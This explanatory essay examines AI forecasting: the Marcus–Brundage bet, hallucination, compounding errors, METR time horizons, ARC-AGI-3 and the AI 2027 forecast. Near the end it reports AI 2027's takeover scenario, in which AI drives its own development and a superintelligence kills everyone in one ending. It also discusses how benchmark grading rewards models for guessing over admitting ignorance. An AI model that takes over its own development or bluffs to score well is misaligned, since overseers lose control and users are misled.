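Brundage can draw a good argument on scientific discovery from mathematics. Mowshowitz said the first truly impressive mathematical result from AI was a solution to the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. AI has since proved other long-open conjectures. Judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts, since it has no Nobel Prize, and whether a famous proof shifts a paradigm. They would also have to decide how much human help is allowed. According to R&D World, Brockman told an interviewer that OpenAI's model solved a physicist's long-standing problem in 12 hours,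 but the physicist had supplied the problem.

The Pulitzer and Oscar tasks are furthest from success. Marcus gives prizeworthy novels as an example of what the smartest people can do and machines can't. Mowshowitz's newsletter dismissed the Commonwealth literary prize in 2026 as "slop", a common insult for AI-generated work, but even if a machine had written a prizewinning entry, one win would not satisfy a task that requires whole books of two kinds.

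If those two tasks remain unmet, Brundage needs all the other eight. With an independent 90% chance on each, he would win only 43% of the time (0.9^8). The tasks are not independent, since one advance in reliability could solve several at once, so his chance at 90% each would be higher than 43%. But the tasks would have to be strongly correlated for his chance to reach the 91% he needed.

A reader told Marcus that the bet's terms favored him because the book, screenplay and discovery tasks demand more than AGI. As a criticism of the bet as a test of AGI, this is fair. Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but a system could fail four of the tasks and still be as capable as most people. The order of difficulty has also been surprising. Marcus and Brundage expected ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks and only the most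 proficient people to manage the last four, yet a machine probably converted proofs before it could reliably learn a new video game.

### Marcus's predictions for 2026

Marcus's first prediction for 2026 was again that AGI would not arrive that year, and this time he extended it to 2027. The prediction has held so far under his own definition of AGI, which requires human-like reliability. Some academics say AGI is already here, but even Brockman put progress toward it at only "70 to 80%" in the spring.

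Brooks's prediction that home robots would be "all demo and very little product" looks correct, and he judged it so in his mid-2026 update. He also predicted that work on new approaches, such as models that learn how the physical world behaves, would increase. He didn't say how to measure this, so almost any increase in research would make the prediction correct.

Marcus's financial prediction has gone badly. He said that 2025 would be known as the year of the peak bubble and the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. In 2026 Anthropic turned a profit, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, and the programming tool Cursor sold for $60 billion, according to Luu. Marcus had said that valuations might rise before they fell, and that people would recognize the turning point only in hindsight. Nobody can call the prediction wrong yet, because he could still say he had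 been right if a crash came in 2028. But an investor who acted on it at the start of 2026 would have missed a good year.

Marcus also wrote that "backlash to Generative AI and radical deregulation will escalate". The backlash grew, and Mowshowitz titled a section of his newsletter "Americans Really Hate AI". But Marcus may also have meant that deregulation would escalate, and the evidence for that is mixed. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary evaluations of the most advanced models, a small step toward oversight. The draft bill it covers would require independent audits of those models' developers, but would also block some state laws for three years.

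His last prediction was that his predictions would be less accurate than the previous year's, because the field had become more open-minded. Errors in the others would support this one.

### What would count as a robust solution?

The Marcus–Brundage bet is easier to score than any of these lists because it has a deadline, a threshold, a budget and judges. It also has an opponent, so at least one informed person expected the other outcome. A forecaster without an opponent can state a probability and compare it with what others were saying at the time. Luu attaches confidence levels to his predictions so he can later check them against what happened. Zitron, by contrast, wrote after an earlier forecast that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found fewer dated statements from him afterwards.

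Marcus's yearly lists of predictions include "no robust solution to hallucinations", which has a date but doesn't define "robust". Even Habryka agreed that it was clearly correct for 2024. But it could mean that models still invent something occasionally, that they do so more often than a careful person, or that businesses still have to check their work. The prediction was correct on all three readings in 2024, so the ambiguity didn't affect the result. As error rates fall, a model could invent facts less often than a careful person and still need checking, and Marcus could keep counting the prediction as correct for as long as anyone can find one invented fact.

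A testable version of the prediction would name a task and a rate. For example, a skeptic could predict that at the end of 2027 the best model will still invent a case in at least one of every 100 legal briefs, with 20 citations in each. A model would have to invent fewer than about one citation in 2,000 to prove this wrong. A tester who found no invented cases in 300 briefs could be about 95% confident that the model had met that standard. The skeptic would also have to say in advance whether the model may use a program that looks up every citation, because a system with such a program could pass the test even if the model itself still invented cases.

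## How can a lasting obstacle be told from a passing fault?

A skeptic who names a task and an error rate has made a testable prediction, but has not yet given a reason to think the fault will last. Critics have sometimes taken passing faults for permanent ones, as Bar-Hillel did with ambiguous words, and carmakers made the opposite mistake about rare events on the road. Five questions help to tell the two apart:

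1. Is the failure real, or did the test produce it?
2. How often does it happen?
3. Is it getting rarer?
4. Can engineers work around it?
5. Is there a reason in principle why it should last?

None of them settles the matter alone, and each can mislead.

### Is the failure real?

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested ordinary language models and reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

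On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest. The researchers concluded that reasoning models only delay the collapse and have "the same fundamental limitations" as ordinary models.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), crediting Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply made two main complaints. The first was that the Apple team wanted every move written out, and the longest lists would not fit within the models' output limits. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would produce the moves, models could solve a tower of fifteen discs. The second complaint was that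 the Apple team marked the models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds only three people.

The complaint about River Crossing is decisive for the puzzles that had no solution. Output limits explain less. If each move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), a list of moves for ten discs needs around 10,000 tokens, and the Apple team allowed 64,000. Yet the models were already failing at about ten discs. One model also completed a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. Neither complaint explains that failure, because the puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. The Apple team suspected that puzzles like it were rare in the training data.

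Lawsen later said he had meant the comment as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but by then people were citing it as a refutation. Almost every test has some flaw, so anyone who dislikes a result can find a reason to dismiss it. A better response is to fix the flaw and rerun the test. Without the impossible puzzles and the very long lists, the Apple results would have been less dramatic, but some of the failures would have remained.

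### How often does it happen?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is meant to measure how often models fail at things people find easy. The Google team started with widely shared examples of such failures and wrote new questions like them. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

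The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They could get every group right at least some of the time, so they did not lack the ability altogether. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

Most of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers all right 0.97^4, or about 89%, of the time. The lower figure mostly reflects how a 3% error rate affects someone who needs several correct answers together. An assistant that handles 50 such questions a day would make one or two mistakes daily. That is tolerable if a person can spot them at a glance, but not if the answers go straight into a hospital's records.

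The error rate depends heavily on which questions are chosen. The Google team kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so errors are probably rarer on ordinary questions than on the exam. But on some other tests, models do far worse than people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses pictures that a viewer has to scan repeatedly, for example to count tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, or 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%.

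The best models nearly pass one of the two vision exams and almost completely fail the other. Some of the difference may come from the models, since the exam with the tangled loops is a few months older. But models have no single error rate for reading pictures, so a skeptic needs the rate on the work the forecast is about.

Vision is still a better candidate for a lasting problem than most of the AI errors that people share. Vision errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Longer reasoning has fixed many other faults, so a fault that resists it may need a different remedy.

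### Is it getting rarer?

Forecasters should treat a fault that has halved in a year differently from one that has not changed in ten. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, models made significant progress on the exam in six months.

A recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come with no instructions. A player has to work out the goal and the rules by experimenting, and then win. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to be easy for people and hard for AI, and people could solve all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores from early September.

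| Model | 2026 | ARC Prize's own test | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at launch | March | 0.37% | No figure |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | No figure |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer | 30.2% | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In July, when the best score was 7.8%, the blogger Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the trend line would have models mastering the benchmark by the end of the year. They did so in about two months. Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

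Part of the jump comes from the scoring. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a good human player needs by the number the AI needs, and squares the result. A system scores 1% if it finishes every level in ten times as many moves as the person, and 63% if it needs 1.26 times as many. An eightfold gain in efficiency can therefore look like a leap from almost no ability to near mastery. The March scores made the models look more helpless than they may have been, and misled anyone who read them as a sign of a deep barrier.

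A flat trend can be as misleading as a steep one, because the results of one method give little evidence about the next. Models did poorly on the original ARC benchmark for years, even as companies trained ever larger ones, and did well only when developers had them reason at length before answering.

Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he was delighted that Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, the foundation agrees that mastering its games does not prove that AGI has arrived.

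### Time horizons above one half

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. But this is the horizon at a 50% success rate, and employers usually want work done more reliably than that.

Much less is known about higher success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon in December 2025 as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. The estimates were rough, with a theoretical upper limit of more than 20 hours for the longer figure.

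METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar. If so, 80% success follows 50% success by a fairly constant interval. The two Opus figures differ by a factor of about 10.7, or 3.4 doublings. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would complete tasks of a given length 80% of the time about a year after they first completed them half the time. This estimate is rough because it rests on one model's figures, which have wide margins of error.

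METR publishes no time horizon for 99% success, so a forecast that needs that level of reliability has no measured trend to support it. Measuring that horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about two tasks in a suite of 200, so a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses companies' own data to argue that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

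Naam is right about the agents' level of ability. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on fewer than half of real research tasks of two to four hours, which is far short of 27 hours. The evidence on the rate of improvement is more mixed. The agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could manage at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. Researchers probably also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

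Some abilities may not follow METR's time-horizon trend. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on two of them. METR staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model to code by running the code it writes, but nobody has an equally quick way to check whether a research idea is good. These results support the view that judgment will lag, though one round of tests cannot show whether the gap is closing.

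The test used to measure progress can change too. METR (2026) revised its task set in January and found that the choice of tasks affected the trend. Even the revised set had few tasks that the newest models could not do. Once a model passes nearly every task, its score stops rising even if the model is still improving.

### Can engineers work around it?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, one of the most discussed objections of that year. Patel had spent many hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick clips for his podcast, and found them mediocre at it. His larger complaint was that the models did not get better, and started each session as they had started the last. A new employee may be of little use at first but improves over six months by noticing mistakes, learning the boss's preferences and practicing.

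Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each one plays until the first wrong note and is then sent away. The teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument, but no instructions would be good enough.

The obvious workaround is to let the model keep notes, but Patel expected this to work badly outside programming. Even in programming, Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement it had made with Patel earlier, because the summary of their conversation no longer included the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, for any office work.

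ARC-AGI-3 has since provided a small test of this. In the foundation's standard test, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% when the surrounding program also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed that reasoning when it grew too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% with the same two changes.

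Patel was right that notes lose something important. But engineers only had to keep what the model had already worked out to fix this, without changing its weights the way learning changes a brain. Astra's better run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for its run with notes alone.

This is still far from six months in a job, because a game is short enough for a program to keep a record of most of what happened. Over months, the record grows too long for a model to read at once, so the program has to condense it, and Patel's summaries went wrong at that step. In late 2026, agents can save notes, search old files and keep their reasoning between steps, but the models in ordinary use still do not update their weights from their work for customers.

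Time horizons do not settle the dispute either. METR says a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Both the people and the models in its tests start without experience of the job. Patel's objection is about what happens after they start, so it could still hold even if a model reached a horizon of a month.

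Workarounds can also give a false impression of progress. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with the help of software that people had written for that game. On an unfamiliar game, with the same kind of help, it scored zero, according to The Decoder. The model had succeeded on the first game by following a solution that people had already worked out. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, sensibly accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software built around the test. A workaround is good evidence against an objection if it works on cases its makers had not seen, or if somebody is willing to pay for a new one each time, as robotaxi companies did when they paid to map each city and hire remote staff.

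### Is there a reason in principle?

Hallucination has outlasted many other faults of language models, and researchers can partly explain why. Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues describe two causes in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

Language models make some errors because some facts have no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows regularities, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model is unlikely to learn it reliably. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that, under its assumptions, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

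The second cause is how people grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then costs nothing, so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *c* points. A model that is right with probability *p* gains on average by answering only if

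*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

With a penalty of three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. With no penalty, it should always answer.

OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, and it got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, got 22% right but only 26% wrong. A benchmark that counts only right answers would rank the older model higher.

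The two causes support different forecasts. Rare facts will always exist, so a model that answers everything from memory will always get some wrong, but companies could change the grading next month. A system that looks facts up, or says it does not know, can also avoid many of the errors that rare facts cause. The paper points out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines all others would never hallucinate. Such a program would be of little use, so the engineering problem is to make a model decline when it should without declining too often.

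Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable because no language model can learn every function that a computer can calculate. No computer program can, however intelligent, so this limit is a reason to doubt AGI only if AGI has to be infallible.

### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has made the best-known argument in principle against language models. In talks from 2023 onwards, he pointed out that these models write one token at a time and that each new token has some chance of taking the answer off course. If each token stays on course with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* tokens do so with probability *p*^*n*, which falls quickly as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this problem.

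| Success at each step | Chance that 100 steps all succeed | Steps before the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

The last column comes from solving *p*^*n* = 0.5, which gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes the manageable task about ten times as long.

This arithmetic also explains part of Apple's result, because a model's score can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. Suppose a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly 99.9% of the time. It will finish a seven-disc tower, which takes 127 moves, 88% of the time, but a ten-disc tower only 36% of the time and a twelve-disc tower less than 2% of the time.

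The weak point is the assumption that one wrong step ruins everything. If every error were fatal, a model would need an error rate of about one in 144,000 tokens to have an even chance of finishing 100,000 tokens of work. Models do finish work of that length, and their error rate is unlikely to be that low. Usually a bad step is not fatal, because the model can detect and correct it. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Programming suits this well because a failed test reveals the mistake, but no such test reveals an invented date in a biography.

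*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, describes an extreme example of repair. Their system solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to a language model proposed a single move, the program discarded answers that looked malformed, and several calls voted on each move.

Voting greatly reduces errors if the voters err independently. Suppose each is right 99% of the time and the program waits until one move is four votes ahead. A wrong move then wins about once in 96 million moves (1 / 99^4), so the whole tower has about a 99% chance of success. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. But the team had told the models what strategy to follow, and each move depended only on the position of the discs and the previous move. Few jobs can be split into such simple steps, and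 voting does not help when the models all make the same mistake.

Errors can also depend on one another in a way that favors LeCun's argument. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, and had them keep a running total over many turns. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When the researchers put more errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones, even when the models were larger. For those models, *p*^*n* overestimates the chance of finishing without an error. Reasoning models did not show this effect, and the best of them carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

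METR's results fit neither a constant rate of random errors nor perfect error repair. At a constant error rate, the horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the horizon for 50% success (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). For Claude Opus 4.5, that would have been 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. METR's figures for GPT-5 suggest that the gap arises because models consistently succeed on some tasks and consistently fail on others. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and varied on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result in all six.

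Many of the failures in those tests therefore come from particular tasks that the model cannot do, whatever their length. Running the model again, or having copies of it vote, will not help with those tasks. Engineers have to find out what the model is missing, and the formula does not predict how long that will take.

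## How much should an unsolved problem lower the odds of a forecast?

Someone who has confirmed that a fault is real, and checked how often it happens and whether it is getting rarer, still has to decide how much to lower the odds of the forecast. Nobody has measured the probabilities this requires, so the calculation has to use illustrative numbers, but it can still show which numbers matter most.

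### One problem

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance, and a skeptic then points out an unsolved problem. The forecaster should ask how likely the problem was to be unsolved today if the milestone is going to be reached, and how likely if it isn't. Say the answers are 60% and 95%.

Now imagine 1,000 forecasts like this one. About 300 will come true, and 180 of those (60%) have the problem unsolved today. The other 700 will fail, and 665 of those (95%) have it unsolved. So out of 845 forecasts with an unsolved problem, 180 come true, which is 21%. This is Bayes' rule. If F means that the forecast comes true and U means that the problem is unsolved today, the rule is

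P(F | U) = P(U | F) P(F) / [P(U | F) P(F) + P(U | not F) P(not F)].

The estimate falls only from 30% to 21% because key problems are often still unsolved a few years before a correctly forecast milestone is reached. The size of the drop from 30% depends on the ratio between two likelihoods: that the problem would be unsolved today if the forecast is right (60%), and that it would be unsolved if the forecast is wrong (95%). If the forecast puts the milestone ten years away, the problem will almost certainly be unsolved today whether or not the forecast is right. With likelihoods of 90% and 95%, the estimate falls only to 29%.

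A solution would have changed the estimate much more. On the same assumptions, 40% of the successful forecasts would have one by now, but only 5% of the failures, so a solution would raise the estimate from 30% to 77%. Evidence changes an estimate a lot only if it was unlikely in one of the two cases, that the forecast is true or that it is false. A skeptic could find such evidence in a remedy that should have worked and didn't. Suppose companies spend two years training models to admit ignorance, and the models invent just as many facts as before. If that result had a 10% chance when the forecast is true and a 50% chance when it is false, the estimate would fall from 30% to 8%.

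The same evidence is easily counted twice. If the forecaster's 30% already allows for the problem, pointing it out again should not change the estimate. Ten examples of invented citations are likewise all examples of one fault. A skeptic who treated them as separate evidence and applied the 0.6 / 0.95 ratio ten times would wrongly cut the estimate from 30% to 0.4%.

### Solution rates

Another approach is to estimate how soon someone will solve the problem. If people solve a quarter of the remaining comparable problems each year, 75% are still unsolved after one year, 56% after two and 42% after three. The chance of a solution within three years is therefore 1 − 0.75^3, or 58%.

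If the milestone needs that solution, its probability can't be higher than 58%. A forecast of 30% is reasonable if everything else has about a 52% chance of going right once the problem is solved (0.58 × 0.52 = 0.30). If a year passes without a solution and the deadline doesn't change, the same calculation gives 23%, and after another year, 13%. An unsolved problem should therefore lower the forecast much more near the deadline than when the forecaster set the date.

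The solution rate is hard to estimate. We can't calculate it from the famous objections that engineers have overcome, because those exclude the problems that remain unsolved. The 2016 survey of researchers is a better source. AI could do ten of its 32 tasks a little over six years later, a rate of roughly 6% a year. But the ARC-AGI-3 games went unsolved for only about six months.

| Share of problems solved each year | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
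|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 17% | 46% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

A single rate also ignores how much problems differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with a 45% chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average chance in the first year is 25%. But after five years nearly all the easy problems have been solved, and a remaining problem has only about a 7% chance of being solved in the next year. A problem that has resisted years of serious effort should therefore have a lower rate than one noticed last month.

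### Several problems at once

Suppose the milestone requires solving five problems, each with a 57.8% chance of being solved within three years. If the problems are independent, the chance of solving all five is 0.578^5, or about 6%. If one advance would solve all of them, the chance is still 57.8%.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Say there is a 40% chance of a general advance that solves all five problems, and that without it engineers have to solve each one separately. If each problem still has a 58% chance of being solved overall, the chance of solving all five is about 40%, and nearly all of that comes from the general advance. The likelihood of such an advance matters much more than how many problems the skeptic can list.

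Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, calls the careless version of this calculation the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination the next year.

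Yudkowsky thinks people go wrong partly because they judge every stage by what they knew at the start. A candidate who has already survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 95%, and they forget that other routes may lead to the same result. Raising the probability of each of eight stages from 80% to 95% raises the overall probability from 17% to 66%.

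Marcus used this kind of calculation against AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* reports that he gave each of eight necessary conditions a 5% chance and multiplied them, which gives the whole scenario odds of about one in 26 billion. But if the conditions tended to succeed or fail together, the same inputs would allow a probability of up to 5%. His estimate is not much use because it can change by a factor of more than a billion depending on an unstated assumption about how the conditions are related.

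Skeptics can fairly answer that multiplying probabilities is valid. A forecast that needs eight things to happen can't be more likely than the least likely of them, and adding detail to a story often makes it more convincing even as it becomes less probable. Refusing to multiply would let forecasters ignore every obstacle. To multiply correctly, a forecaster estimates the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones have been met, and leaves out any the milestone doesn't require. Marcus's conditions were for the entire scenario, including its politics, and most of that scenario could be wrong without changing when AI learns to program.

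Skeptics should apply the same test to their own forecasts. One might say that AI progress will stall only if computing power stops growing so fast, new training methods stop working, and companies fail to find a way around both. If each has a 50% chance, multiplying them gives a stall only a 12.5% chance, so this method makes a stall look unlikely just as easily as it makes AGI look unlikely.

### Comparable with what?

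All these calculations depend on the starting probability. Forecasters often use a base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, but choosing those cases is difficult.

Executives made 18 forecasts about driverless cars that fell due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's strict count none came true. AI reached or beat the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks in the survey made at the end of 2024. The State of AI Report counts 33 hits among its 69 yearly predictions. Laplace's rule is a simple way to turn small counts like these into probabilities. It adds one success and one failure to the record, so none out of 18 becomes 1/20, or 5%.

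| Comparison class | Record | Starting probability | After allowing for one unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' dates for driverless cars | 0 of 18 | 5% | 3% |
| Past dates for AGI, if ten have expired | 0 of 10 | 8% | 5% |
| Mixed year-ahead predictions about AI | 33 of 69 | 48% | 37% |
| Median benchmark forecasts for 2025 | 4 of 5 | 71% | 61% |

The last column uses the earlier values of 0.6 and 0.95. Choosing one class over another changes the answer by up to 58 percentage points, while the unsolved problem never changes it by more than about 11. People who argue over a fault may really disagree about whether AGI is more like a driverless car or a benchmark.

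Past predictions of when AGI would arrive are the least informative reference class. Every predicted date that has passed was wrong, but that would also be true the day before AGI arrived. This record is a good reason to distrust people who keep announcing dates, but it is much weaker evidence against a new date supported by a different argument. The number of failures also depends on whose predictions one counts.

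The driverless car class is most relevant when a milestone needs reliable work in uncontrolled conditions. Benchmarks are a better guide when a program can check the result and companies can train on similar tasks. Averaging the two classes makes sense for a forecast that falls between them. Equal weights would give 38%, but the wide gap between the classes is a reason to treat that number with caution.

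### How AI 2027 turned problems into months

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, led the project, and Scott Alexander helped with the writing. In the scenario, a company has a superhuman coder by March 2027. This sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. A superintelligence exists by the end of the year, and in one of the two endings it later kills everyone.

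The date in the title of *AI 2027* was earlier than its writers expected. At the launch, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario was roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed and that Kokotajlo's own median was 2028.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each working on average 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

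One of the two methods Jurkovic and Lifland used was to extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon. In March 2025 the best public model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success, and they estimated that the horizon doubled about every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of work, or 250 hours. Lifland put it at ten years, to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real ones. Each gave a 40% or 45% chance that growth would accelerate, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

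| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | With steady doublings | With each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Their full model made further adjustments, including one for AI's help with its own development.

The other method is closer to an engineering objection. The forecasters started with a forecast of when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, and then listed what such an AI would still be unable to do. For each gap, they estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate would close it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

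| Gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A company's own specialized work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
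| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide because the ranges were very wide. Lifland's 80% range for working without ready-made tests ran from less than a month to almost four years. In the model, if one gap proved hard, the others probably would too. This assumption was a sensible way to avoid both extremes of the multiplication problem.

The forecasters considered factors outside the models as well as the models themselves. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033, all later than the date in the story.

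### The critics and their replies

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed mainly at its accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for all doublings can never exceed 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite by the end of 2028, even if it starts at a billionth of a second. Raising the required horizon from 250 hours to ten years, an 80-fold increase, delays the milestone by only eight months.

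This is a serious flaw for anyone weighing unsolved problems because, on that curve, no difficulty that shows up as a need for longer tasks can cause much delay. The skeptics' objection was therefore partly ruled out by assumption. According to *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, titotal also complained that the authors had no evidence for the 10% figure and had treated it as certain. titotal fitted another accelerating curve to the same data about equally well, and it reached a horizon of only a few months by 2030.

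Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected several mistakes. His revised model moved the median from 2027 to 2029 on the time horizon method, and from 2028 to 2030 on the method that adds up gaps. He and Jurkovic later reported an error in their code that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development and made the median about nine months too early. They still defended using intuition, arguing that there isn't enough evidence to settle the question by extending trends.

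A simpler model still involves guesswork, because extending a steady trend means guessing that it will stay steady.

 Lifland and Jurkovic at least wrote their guesses down, so other people could see which ones mattered.

*The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* also charges that the model left out unsolved problems such as hallucination, planning and reasoning. This is only partly fair, because the model had no entry for hallucination but did allow time for several other weaknesses and for "anything else". The better complaint is that nobody knew how much time to allow. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch argued that an AI that had mastered RE-Bench might still be very far from doing a real engineer's job. Its forecasters allowed 18.3 months for learning to work without ready-made tests, six times as long as Jurkovic did.

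A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to listing gaps at all, because people tend to discover new ones after AI has closed the old ones. The respondent said that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the real goal, but conceded that people once made the same mistake about chess. If closing the listed gaps revealed new ones that took half as long to close, and each later round took half as long as the one before, the total time would double, and Lifland's 42.5 months would become 85.

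### Skeptical forecasts from the same year

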